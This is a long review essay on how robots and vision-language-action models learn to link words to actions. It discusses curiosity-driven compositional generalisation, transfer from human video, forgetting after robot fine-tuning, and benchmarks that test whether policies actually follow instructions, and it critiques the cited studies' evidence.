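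The untrained commands may also have been less new to the robot than they seem. The feedback voice names any goal the robot achieves, so a robot that happened to nudge a green cone to the left may have received "push left green cone" as feedback long before the test. Robots with full curiosity earned extra reward for surprising feedback, which would have encouraged them to seek such sentences. Because the network processes commands and feedback with separate encoders, the robot would still have had to connect the command with the earlier feedback without ever earning a reward for that command. That is an achievement, but a smaller one than acting on a combination it had never met in any form.

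In every version of the experiment, success on trained commands rose well before success on untrained ones. The robots first learned particular commands and only later treated the words as parts they could recombine. Tinker and colleagues compare this with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's "verb islands" proposal that children first use each verb in a few fixed contexts. The researchers had also expected the robots to learn simple actions before complex ones, and the 2025 version of the paper reported that order, from "watch" through "be near" to pushing. In the revised version, "push left" and "push right" still came late, but there was no statistically significant difference in how fast the robots learned the other four verbs.

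The size of the vocabulary had the largest effect. The smallest version used four verbs, four colours and three shapes, which make 48 commands. The researchers again trained the robots on a third of the commands. Success on untrained commands fell to 29%, though elsewhere the paper gives a figure of about 25%, as does OIST. Success on trained commands stayed just as high, so the robots had learned the movements but failed at combining the words.

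The smallest version led to much worse generalisation than the full version, despite giving the network far more practice per command. If the 60,000 attempts are spread evenly, each of the 16 commands in the smallest version gets 3,750 attempts, while each of the 60 in the full version gets about 1,000. But the full version trains each verb in more commands, 10 on average against 4 in the smallest version. A network trained on "push left" with only four objects can succeed by learning four separate responses.

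Tinker and colleagues suggest that the experience a learner needs may grow with the number of words, here 6 + 6 + 5 = 17, rather than with the number of possible commands, 6 × 6 × 5 = 180. The experiment can't settle this because it always used a third of the possible commands for training, so it doesn't show whether fewer would have been enough. The researchers say the idea needs testing at a much larger scale.

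### Two commands with swapped meanings

Young children often say "went" correctly, later switch to "goed", and then return to "went". A plot of their accuracy over time is U-shaped. The usual explanation is that they first repeat what they have heard, then learn the rule for past tenses and apply it too widely, and finally learn which verbs are exceptions.

To see whether robots would do something similar, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. They rewarded the robot for being near the green pole when the command was "watch magenta pillar", and for watching the magenta pillar when the command was "be near green pole". All other commands kept their normal meanings.

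In nine of the ten robots trained with the swap, success on the swapped commands rose, fell, and then climbed above its earlier peak. Ten robots trained without the swap improved steadily on the same two commands. The researchers scored each curve by how much better a dip fitted it than a steady trend did, and by how deep and wide the dip was. Robots trained with the swap had significantly higher scores (p = 0.0001). The comparison with ordinary training makes the result convincing because it shows that these two commands don't always go through a dip.

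After 60,000 epochs, the robots succeeded in 83% of tests on trained commands, 74% on untrained ones and 51% on the swapped pair, where individual robots ranged from 5% to 90%. Robots without a swap scored 11 percentage points higher on untrained commands, so the two exceptions may have made the general pattern harder to learn.

The researchers then examined the network of the seventh of the ten robots at three checkpoints. They plotted its internal estimate for each "watch" and "be near" command as a point in two dimensions. To choose the axes, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points differs most.

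| Checkpoint | Map of "watch" and "be near" commands |
|---|---|
| 15,000 epochs | No clear groups |
| 30,000 epochs | Two groups, one for each verb, with both swapped commands grouped by their words |
| 60,000 epochs | Two groups, but "watch magenta pillar" lies near the "be near" commands and "be near green pole" near the "watch" commands |

At 30,000 epochs the network had grouped "watch magenta pillar" with the other "watch" commands because of its wording, although the reward was for a different action. Children make a similar mistake when they apply the regular past-tense ending to "go" and say "goed". By 60,000 epochs, the network had moved each swapped command to the group that matched its rewarded action.

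Tinker and colleagues call this representational redescription, the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith's term for reorganising knowledge so that it becomes more abstract and more widely usable. The term fits the change between 15,000 and 30,000 epochs, when groups formed around verbs. It fits the later change less well, because moving two commands to new neighbours stores two exceptions without making the knowledge more abstract.

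The published paper presents the U-shape as one of five hypotheses that the researchers set out to test, but in OIST's announcement Tinker says it "came as a complete surprise to us", because they had built nothing into the model to handle exceptions. If so, the researchers explained the U-shape after seeing it, and the experiment did not confirm a prediction. They could have predicted it, since David Rumelhart and James McClelland obtained a similar curve in 1986 from a network that learned English past tenses.

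### An arm that learned from recordings

An earlier study from the same group varied the vocabulary of a robot that learned from demonstrations, without rewards or exploration. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues recorded a real robot arm as a program moved it through tasks with small coloured blocks. They made ten recordings for each of the 40 combinations of five colours and eight verb phrases, such as "grasp", "move left" and "put on blue". A neural network learned to reproduce the camera images, the joint angles and the sentence together.

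This network plans movements by search, without an actor (a component that selects actions directly). When it receives a command, its weights stay fixed and the search adjusts its internal variables over 50 rounds, until the sentence it predicts matches the command. The movement it predicts at that point becomes the plan. Each plan took several minutes to compute, and the researchers scored the plans against recordings instead of running them on the arm. They also used the network in reverse, to produce a sentence naming a recorded action.

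The table gives results for training on about 80% of the combinations. "Familiar" means a trained command with the blocks in new positions, and "new" means an untrained combination. Lower plan errors are better.

| Colours × verb phrases | Plan error, familiar | Plan error, new | Correct naming, familiar | Correct naming, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 8 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| 5 × 6 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 70.0% | 61.7% |
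| 5 × 3 | 0.035 | 0.062 | 71.7% | 62.0% |
| 3 × 3 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 71.4% | 59.0% |

A larger vocabulary improves performance on new combinations a good deal but hardly affects performance on familiar commands. Variety was not enough by itself, though. When training included only 40% of the 5 × 8 combinations, the plan error on new ones rose to 0.071, slightly worse than for the smallest set with 77% of its combinations in training. The average errors also understate how often the plans failed, because a failed plan can be numerically close to the correct one. Most failures were smooth, plausible movements with the wrong block, or the wrong action with the right block.

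Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also mapped the commands. With the two larger vocabularies, the verb phrases were arranged in much the same way for every colour, and the untrained combinations fell roughly where that arrangement would put them, whereas the arrangement differed from colour to colour with the two smaller vocabularies. The simulated crane's map became similarly regular during ordinary training. At 30,000 epochs the order of the verbs still broke down for some colours, mainly among "touch the top", "push left" and "push right", but at 60,000 it was the same for all of them.

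Tinker and colleagues use the earlier arm study to argue that learning through curiosity generalises better than learning from demonstrations. They compare a rise from about 25% to 85% in their own study with a rise from 57% to 71% in the arm study. However, the 85% measures success at carrying out commands, whereas the 71% measures the arm network's success at naming actions it observed. The arm network also named familiar combinations correctly only 72.5% of the time, which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute to noisy camera images. With the largest vocabulary, its accuracy was therefore only 1.5 percentage points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Both studies found that variety helps, but they can't show which way of learning is better.

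### What the saved networks explain

OIST's announcement describes networks of this kind as "transparent by design", because researchers can read their internal states. Developers can read the activations of any network they own, including a VLA's, but the crane's network is easier to understand. It is small, with 4 million weights and 17 words, and its design makes the estimate for the command depend only on the words and the weights. If "watch magenta pillar" has different neighbours at two checkpoints, training must have changed how the network encodes the sentence, because what the robot saw or did just before doesn't affect the estimate.

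Developers can also inspect a robot's behaviour through its forward model. Tinker and colleagues let a robot see only the first picture of an attempt, then fed it its own predictions in place of sensor readings. When told to touch the top of a yellow pillar, a fully trained robot still succeeded, and its predicted pictures stayed mostly accurate. At the halfway checkpoint, the same robot moved towards an object that existed only in its predictions. In that case a developer can see what went wrong, because the error appears in the predicted pictures before the robot acts on it.

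Researchers who control the training can also test explanations of how an ability came about. Switching off curiosity affected the speed of learning more than the final result. When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues removed their network's visual attention and working memory and retrained it from scratch, the error in its predicted images for new combinations almost quadrupled, from 0.025 to 0.096. An equivalent test on a VLA would require retraining its backbone, which is expensive.

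The maps are weaker evidence about what causes an action. A two-dimensional map leaves out most of the directions in which the points differ, so two commands that look close may be far apart in the network. Even an accurate map shows only that the encoding of a command changed along with the behaviour. To show that the encoding produces the behaviour, someone would have to directly move the encoding of "watch magenta pillar" back among those of the other "watch" commands and check whether the robot watches the pillar again.

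None of this explains why one robot ended at 5% on the swapped commands and another at 90%. They had the same design, commands and amount of practice. The only differences came from random numbers, which affect the starting weights, the positions of objects and the noise in the movements. Chance made the difference, but knowing that doesn't identify the event that mattered. The halfway checkpoint might not have helped either. A developer who looked at the seventh robot then would have found the swapped commands in the wrong groups and could have explained the dip, but would still have needed a way to tell whether the robot would recover.

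Researchers could use saved checkpoints to restart a successful robot from several points in its training, each time with new random numbers, and find out when its success stops depending on luck. They could also give robots the same starting weights but different experiences. A public dataset, *Robotic agents for "Curiosity-driven development of language"*, contains the robots' training records, the final weights of many of them and the code, so other groups could begin this work.

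### Infants, larger worlds and larger robots

Tinker says in OIST's announcement that the curious robots reach "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language" in half the time. The paper more cautiously describes the model as a simplified abstraction of human development and a platform for studying particular mechanisms, not a full account of how people acquire language. Infants have months of sensing, moving and social contact before they learn words, and adults adjust what they say and make tasks easier for them. The robot starts from scratch and can't ask for help or clarification. Tani adds that the robots "are not thinking like children".

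The robots practise few different commands, but they need around 60,000 attempts to perform reliably, and Tinker and colleagues list this slowness as a limitation. The need for so many attempts weakens the comparison with children, whose ability to generalise is puzzling because they do it from few examples as well as from few combinations.

It is also uncertain whether children's curiosity resembles the robot's reward. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in a game similar to Minecraft. It tested three measures: information gain, the variety of situations visited, and the degree of influence over the game world. Information gain is the closest of these to the crane's curiosity reward, but it tracked the children's progress in exploring less closely than the other two did.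 These children were much older than infants, and a correlation doesn't show what motivated them.

The 85.1% applies to a world with three-part commands, clean colours and no synonyms, where a program determines whether the robot has succeeded. The effect of variety has better support, because it appeared in two different robots, one learning from rewards and the other from recordings of a real arm. It suggests that a developer with a limited budget for recording should show each word with many different objects and actions before repeating the same few tasks. The order of learning is harder to apply to VLAs, because the crane had to learn what "red" and "push" refer to while it was learning to move, whereas a VLA's backbone has already been trained on both words in many combinations before its first robot demonstration.

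## What large models gain and lose as robot training proceeds

Robot training can build on or damage the connections between words and pictures that a VLA's backbone already has. To test which happens, researchers train copies of a model on different data, or compare one model before and after robot training. Copies of a large model are expensive to train, so these comparisons use only a few. OIST's group could train its simulated crane ten times under each condition, which developers of large VLAs can rarely afford.

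### When human video starts to help

Recording a person doing a chore is easier than operating a robot by remote control. But a human hand looks and moves differently from a robot's gripper, so a policy may learn nothing useful from the recording. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied when policies do learn from such recordings.

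The researchers gave people a head camera and a small camera on each wrist, and recorded 14 hours of them doing four chores. Software tracked the head and 17 points on each hand, and converted the hand's path into the kind of movement command a robot arm uses. Video doesn't reliably show how far a hand has closed around an object, so the policy had to learn when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. No part of the training objective specifically matched hands to grippers.

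Each test included something that only the human recordings covered.

| Test | Covered only by human recordings | Counts as success | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | The kitchen | All three bottles on the rack | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | The bedroom | Necklace and hair clip both in the right place | 25% | 50% |
| Table clearing | New objects, such as kitchen tools | Each item in the right bin | 53% | 63% |
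| Egg sorting | Sorting by colour | Each egg in the right carton | 57% | 78% |

The paper describes the score as nearly doubling. This is fair for the first two tests, but the average over all four rises from 41.8% to 65.5%, which is closer to one and a half times.

Egg sorting is the most informative test because the robot data contained no sorting. The model trained only on robot data could pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it chose the carton at random. A model that was also trained on the human recordings placed four more eggs correctly on average.

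In the spice and dresser tests, the model first outputs a subtask in words and then moves the robot. Adding human recordings to only one of these steps helped less than adding them to both. When only the wording step had them, the robot sometimes took a bottle that was already on the tray when the subtask was "pick up the spice bottle". When only the movement step had them, the wording step kept repeating that subtask long after the robot had picked up the bottle.

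In the main experiment, Kareer and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning from six starting points, each with and without the human recordings. One was a vision-language model with no robot training. Four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, all recorded on the types of robot used in the tests. The sixth had also trained on data from many other robots.

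Human recordings did not help from the first two starting points. They helped a good deal from 75% upwards, and most after training on many kinds of robot. In the dresser test, they did not help up to 50% and may have done harm. In egg sorting, the model with human recordings kept improving as its earlier training became more varied, while the model without them soon stopped improving. Earlier robot training increased how much the model learned from people demonstrating the sorting rule, though it could not teach the rule itself.

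It is less clear that variety was the reason. A model trained on a quarter of the combinations was probably also trained on fewer demonstrations, and the paper describes no comparison that holds the number of demonstrations constant.

### Overlap inside the network

To explain the gain, Kareer and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' activations for human and robot recordings. They averaged the activations from the backbone's last layer and plotted them with t-SNE, which arranges points on a flat map so that close neighbours mostly stay close. In models without earlier robot training, the human and robot points formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as that training became more varied, and models with more overlap did better in the tests. The researchers infer that varied training gives a model representations that don't depend on whose body is moving, which makes the transfer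 possible.

The overlap between human and robot activations could plausibly explain why human recordings help, but the evidence is a correlation across six models. Those models differed in their earlier training, which could have produced the overlap and the better scores independently. A test of the cause would change the overlap but not the earlier training, for example by fine-tuning the best model with an added penalty that keeps human and robot activations apart. If human recordings then stopped helping, there would be much stronger evidence that the overlap is the cause.

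Overlap can also be a bad sign. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, used the same kind of map for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife". The words formed separate clusters in two vision-language models but overlapped in OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion weights, which the researchers interpreted as damage. A network that had lost every distinction would also show complete overlap between people and robots. The test scores of Kareer's models rule this out, but the map alone could not.

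A later study casts more doubt on the proposed cause. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, measured the separation with a number:

R = distance between the human and robot averages ÷ spread within the two groups

R is the distance between the average human and robot activations, divided by their spread. If the averages are 6 apart and the spread is 2, R is 3, and if the averages move to 2 apart, R falls to 1. R fell in the VLA as the researchers added human recordings. They also trained a world-action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's movements. Its R did not fall consistently, but it too became better at predicting robot movements. In that design, at least, human recordings helped without human and robot activations becoming more alike.

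### Labels that make poor demonstrations useful

Robot data vary in quality as well as content. Suppose 30% of the recordings of a laundry task show neat folds and the rest show sloppy ones. A policy that imitates the whole set faithfully will fold neatly about 30% of the time. π0.7's quality labels let the developers ask for neat folds, and the model can still use the sloppy recordings to learn how cloth behaves.

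Ai and colleagues randomly remove parts of the prompt during training, so that the model can work with whatever parts it gets. The labels for speed, quality and mistakes are all missing from 15% of the examples, for instance. Removing them also allows the developers to exaggerate a label's effect on the running robot, using a method called classifier-free guidance. The model computes its output with the labels and without them, and the program combines the two:

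guided output = output with labels + β × (output with labels − output without labels)

For example, if the action expert outputs a velocity of 1.2 with the labels and 1.0 without them, and β is 1.7, the guided velocity is 1.2 + 1.7 × 0.2 = 1.54. The developers used values of β between 1.3 and 2.2.

The prompt can also include pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image model with 14 billion weights generates them from the current view and the subtask. These pictures were critical to the robot's success when the developers told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, a task its training data only showed in reverse. Part of the explanation for that success therefore lies in the image model, which was trained on other data.

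To test the labels, the developers trained one version of π0.7 without them and another without recordings of earlier models at work. Both did worse than the full model on espresso making, box building and laundry, mainly because they completed fewer tasks per hour. The developers also ranked laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models from scratch, with and without labels, on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew and its average quality fell, but without labels, adding the poorer data could make the model worse. Since each pair of models used the same demonstrations, the labels are the likely reason for the difference.

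The developers also tested the effect of variety by training one model without the 20% of the data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse on short tasks for which the developers had collected no data, such as wiping headphones with a cloth. This is a better test of variety than comparing different fractions of the data, because both models had the same amount. However, the most varied 20% may also have contained the movements most similar to the test tasks. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that in a dataset this large they can't say for certain which tasks are new.

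The same uncertainty affects the developers' most impressive example of transfer. π0.7 folded shirts on a large two-armed robot for which they had no laundry data, and succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators who had never folded a shirt with that robot succeeded in 80.6%. People who demonstrated folding on smaller robots often tilted the gripper, but π0.7 held it vertically, which suits the larger arms. The developers describe this as a strategy the model discovered, but the model may have carried the grip over from other tasks, since the training data included that robot packing bags and organising containers.

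### A check with more human data

Yuan and colleagues tested what happens when the amount of human video grows and the robot data stay the same, which neither result above shows. They used about 350 hours of robot recordings and up to 1,850 hours of human video, training models on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the human video. Three quarters of the training examples came from people each time, so at 1% the models repeatedly trained on the same 19 hours or so.

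The models then predicted movements in robot recordings held back from training. As the amount of data rose from 1% to 100%, the VLA's error in predicting wrist position fell by 20.2% on a real two-armed robot and by 14.6% on a simulated one. The error fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so on the real robot each tenfold increase removed about a tenth of the starting error. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position showed no consistent improvement. The researchers suggest that small errors in tracking human hands hide such fine detail, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments on contact.

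The effect on completed tasks is less certain. After further training on the simulated robot's own data, the VLA that had started with 1% of the human material succeeded in 38.3% of attempts, and the one that had started with all of it succeeded in 43.8%. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so the difference is 13 successes. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so a gap of 5.4 points could easily be chance.

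These results support part of what the earlier papers claim. Human video improves a VLA's predictions of robot movement, and captions matter, as π0.7's developers would expect. When Yuan and colleagues cut each caption to one verb and one object, errors rose on both robots. Their evidence that varied video helps is weaker. Training on a single source of human video gave errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as training on a similar amount from several sources, but they say the amount of robot supervision also differed. Their main experiment didn't vary the robot data, so it doesn't test Kareer's finding that varied robot training has to come first.

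### What "emergent" means here

Kareer's paper and the π0.7 paper both have "emergent" or "emergence" in their titles. In research on language models, an ability is usually called emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and its appearance could not have been predicted from the trend among the small ones. This is a claim about the shape of the curve of performance against model size, so it depends on how many sizes were tested and how performance was measured.

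| Study | What the researchers varied | Levels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | Variety of earlier robot training | 6 | Task scores, with and without human video | No gain from human video at first, large gains later |
| Ai and colleagues, laundry | Share of demonstrations used | 4, with and without labels | Laundry performance | Steady improvement with labels |
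| Ai and colleagues, new tasks | Which 20% of the data they removed | 2, plus the full model | Performance on short new tasks | Much worse without the most varied data |
| Yuan and colleagues | Amount of human video | 5 | Error in predicted movements | Gradual improvement in wrist position |

Only Kareer's curve could show a threshold, and the paper says that transfer emerges past "a critical threshold". With six points, the threshold could lie anywhere between 25% and 75%, and the sixth point adds a different kind of data instead of more of the same. The scores are also noisy because each comes from 20 to 40 attempts, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of 8 to 11 percentage points. Measuring a jump in the benefit of human video between two neighbouring levels means comparing four such rates, which raises the standard error to 16 to 22 points, so even a 30-point jump could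 be noise on the tests scored as success or failure.

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. The spice test counts as a success only if all three bottles reach the rack. If the robot places each bottle with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p³. As p rises from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8, the success rate rises from 6% to 22% to 51%. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because human video also helped much more after varied training in egg sorting, which gives credit for each egg.

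Kareer and colleagues expected the effect. They set out to test whether the ability to learn from human video appears with scale, as comparable abilities had in language models. But the paper gives no prediction of the scale at which this would happen. A developer with a different dataset couldn't use the result to work out how much robot data to collect before human video becomes worthwhile.

In the π0.7 paper, "emergent" mostly describes abilities for which nobody collected data, such as folding shirts on the larger robot. The evidence is one model's success, without a performance curve that turns upwards. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% on tasks or task-robot combinations that they consider new, against over 90% on many familiar ones. They suggest that the model may be remixing skills from other situations, and argue that such remixing is compositional generalisation.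 That is reasonable, but it means the ability depends on how close the training data came to the new task, which is easy to miss when the ability is called "emergent".

### What OpenVLA lost

OpenVLA's developers made it by training Prismatic, a vision-language model, on a large collection of robot recordings. Kachaev and colleagues tested how this training affected the model's general knowledge. In a simulator, they put a carrot and several boards showing different symbols in front of a robot arm. The instruction named one symbol, and the robot had to put the carrot on the board showing it. Prismatic can't move an arm, so they showed it the same scene and asked whether it could see the symbol and whether the board was on the left, in the centre or on the right.

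| Symbols | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69% | 69% |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% |
| Weather symbols | 62% | 32% |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% |

Answering a question and placing a carrot are different tasks, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. The colour results make the comparison more convincing, because the movement is the same. If OpenVLA had failed mainly because it handled the carrot badly, it should have done worse on colours too. The researchers suggest that the model kept its knowledge of colours because they occur in robot data and help with control, and lost knowledge that it never needed for the robot data. They could have tested this explanation by, for example, adding weather symbols to the robot data, but they didn't.

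The study also tested the model before and after further fine-tuning on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to recognise 100 kinds of object in ordinary photographs. Its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.5%. The paper calls this a substantial reduction, but it is far smaller than the losses on signs. The two tests measure different things, and an intermediate layer may still separate objects well when the model can no longer act on their names.

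Developers can try to prevent the damage by leaving the visual part of the model alone. When Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's image encoder during the fine-tuning, success fell to between 1% and 5% in every test. They had more success with an added term in the training loss:

total loss = action loss + 0.2 × alignment loss

The alignment loss is lower when activations in the middle of the network more closely resemble those of a separate, frozen vision model. Adding this loss to training raised success with unfamiliar objects from 49% to 61%, and success with reworded instructions from 74% to 83%. The model also did better on colours and shapes. But its score on weather symbols was 27%, no better than before, so preserving its visual representations did not restore its lost knowledge of those symbols.

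### Writing movements as words

In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) blame the forgetting on a mismatch between a vision-language model's original training data and the robot data it is later trained on. Many VLAs represent movements as rarely used symbols from the model's vocabulary, or add an untrained action expert. Either way, training has to change the model a great deal before it produces useful movements. The researchers' method, VLM2VLA, writes each movement as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimetres". They found that, before any robot training, their base model, Gemma 3, gave movements written this way a much higher probability than movements written as rarely used symbols.

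The smaller mismatch let them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. A correction of rank 32 consists of two narrow tables with 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers in total, or 1.6% as many. Even a correction this small may harm the model. Kachaev and colleagues also fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 32, and their probe's accuracy still fell. This fits the argument that LoRA protects a model only when the new data resemble the old.

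Hancock and colleagues report that their model kept over 85% of the base model's performance on tests that ask questions about pictures. They also ran over 800 trials on a real robot, which handled some new tasks and instructions in several languages. However, after each group of movements, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro decided whether to repeat the subtask or go on to the next, so some of the robot's success may be due to Gemini. The movements were also simple, since the model controlled only the gripper's position and not its rotation. The study is evidence that a VLA can keep its general knowledge, but weaker evidence that it can do so while learning control as fine as π0.7's.

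### Three things a robot can forget

A VLA can also lose its responsiveness to instructions. *Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls this lock-in and deals with steerability after fine-tuning on little data. A policy is steerable if changing the instruction changes what it does. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a VLA on fifty demonstrations of "put the bowl in the drawer", all in one kitchen. As with the arm and the red cup, ignoring the words then doesn't raise the policy's training loss. Training doesn't have to destroy the link between words and movements, but the loss doesn't penalise the policy for losing it.

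Research published in March 2026 seems to contradict these accounts. It found that pretrained VLAs resist forgetting in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another. Researchers in that field usually measure forgetting as the average, over all earlier tasks, of

success just after learning the task − success at the end of training

If a robot opens a drawer in 90% of attempts after learning to do so, and in 85% after learning five more tasks, researchers count the drop of 5 percentage points as forgetting. This measure doesn't cover other knowledge, such as what weather symbols mean, unless one of the tasks involved it. It also doesn't show how well the robot follows new instructions, because researchers normally repeat the old task with its old wording.

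Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things. A model can lose sign recognition, as OpenVLA did, and still remember robot tasks well. Kachaev's explanation for the colours would account for both. If training preserves what robot data use, the model should retain earlier robot tasks better than knowledge no robot task has needed. A locked-in policy could also score well on continual learning if each old task has its own scene and the policy can recognise the task from the picture.

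The different measures explain only part of the conflict. If fine-tuning damages how a model represents objects in general, some earlier robot tasks ought to suffer too, especially those that depend on telling similar objects apart. The training procedure may also matter, because developers doing continual learning often mix old demonstrations into the new training, and a customer who fine-tunes on a single task may not. The old demonstrations would protect old tasks whether or not pretraining had made the model robust.

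One experiment could separate these possibilities. A developer would fine-tune a VLA on several tasks in turn, once with old demonstrations mixed in and once without, and save a checkpoint after each task. They would then test every checkpoint on the earlier tasks, on new instructions in the earlier scenes, and on the boards with symbols. If only the scores on the symbols fell, the model would be losing knowledge that its robot tasks don't use. If responses to new instructions got worse while performance on the old tasks held up, the model would have lock-in that tests on the old tasks don't detect.

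## Tests that change the instruction or the scene

A customer who runs a policy over the network can't inspect its weights or activations, but can change its input and watch what the arm does. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up the cup from a table that also holds a bowl. The customer can change either the instruction or the scene while keeping the other fixed.

The tester first has to work out what a policy that uses its input properly would do. If "pick up the cup" is changed to "grab the mug", the robot should do the same as before, so success shows little, because a policy that ignores words would also succeed. Success with an empty instruction shows only that the robot can manage without words. Changing the instruction to "pick up the bowl" is more informative, because a policy that ignores words will still pick up the cup. Moving the cup tests whether the arm follows it, and changing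 the camera or the lighting tests whether the policy still works when the same task looks different.

Failures are ambiguous too. A robot told to pick up the bowl may fail because it ignored the words or because it can't grip bowls. Recording which object the gripper touches first helps to tell the two causes apart.

### From over 90% to zero

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tasks in LIBERO's standard test have the same instructions, objects and goals as the training tasks, and differ only in barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A policy that memorised each task could therefore score very well.

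Researchers tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task, after changing the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. The models succeeded in over 90% of standard attempts, according to their paper, but their success rates mostly fell to around zero when objects were moved or the instruction named a different task. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of attempts on LIBERO's Goal subset after objects were moved, while the other two scored 0.

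The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5's fell to zero at roughly 0.4. If the unit is a metre, those distances are 20 and 40 centimetres, so a slight shift was not enough to make the models fail every time.

Zhou and colleagues also describe single episodes. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the robot was told to fetch the dressing and grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle had been. When the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot fetched the dressing as usual. They attribute all three results to rote memorisation. That explanation fits the first two well, although imitation training rarely includes examples of a robot declining an impossible request. The nonsense instruction is no better evidence of memorisation than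 an empty instruction would be.

### Ten models and seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Layout" means added distracting objects or a moved target, and "start pose" is the arm's initial position.

| Model | Standard | Camera | Start pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
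| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all subsets | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
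| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Average drop in points | – | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

Moving the camera and changing the start pose did the most harm. Some changes doubled the camera's distance and others swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. They moved only the outside camera, which helps explain why OpenVLA-OFT did so much better with a wrist camera than without one. When they blacked out the outside camera, models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

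Rewording the instructions had the second-smallest effect. Fei and colleagues infer that the models tend to ignore language, but the results for separate subsets of LIBERO fit this inference less well. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on the Object subset, where each scene has one task, and in 53.2% on the Goal subset, where a scene has several. For π0 the figures were 70.0% and 39.3%. Rewording did more harm where the robot needed the words to choose a task, which suggests that the models were using them there.

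These subset figures come from the released benchmark of 10,030 test tasks, which Fei and colleagues selected from 14,000 candidates. They left out tasks that all or most models had solved, so the scores measure performance on difficult variations rather than typical ones.

### How much do the words matter?

A few success rates are enough for a rough answer. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three models with the correct instruction, with no instruction, and with an instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene. These are the models' success rates on the Object subset.

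| Model | Correct instruction | No instruction | Different instruction: did the new task | Different instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.0% | 97.6% |
| π0 | 98.8% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 56.6% | 5.8% | 66.8% |

Removing the instruction lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only from 98.4% to 98.2%, and the model never performs the new task when given a different instruction. In these scenes, the instruction has almost no effect on what the model does.

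Removing the words lowers π0's score from 98.8 to 26.8. But π0 never completed the new task, so the words affect whether it works at all without giving the user control over which object it fetches. A tester who only removed the words might wrongly conclude that π0 follows instructions closely.

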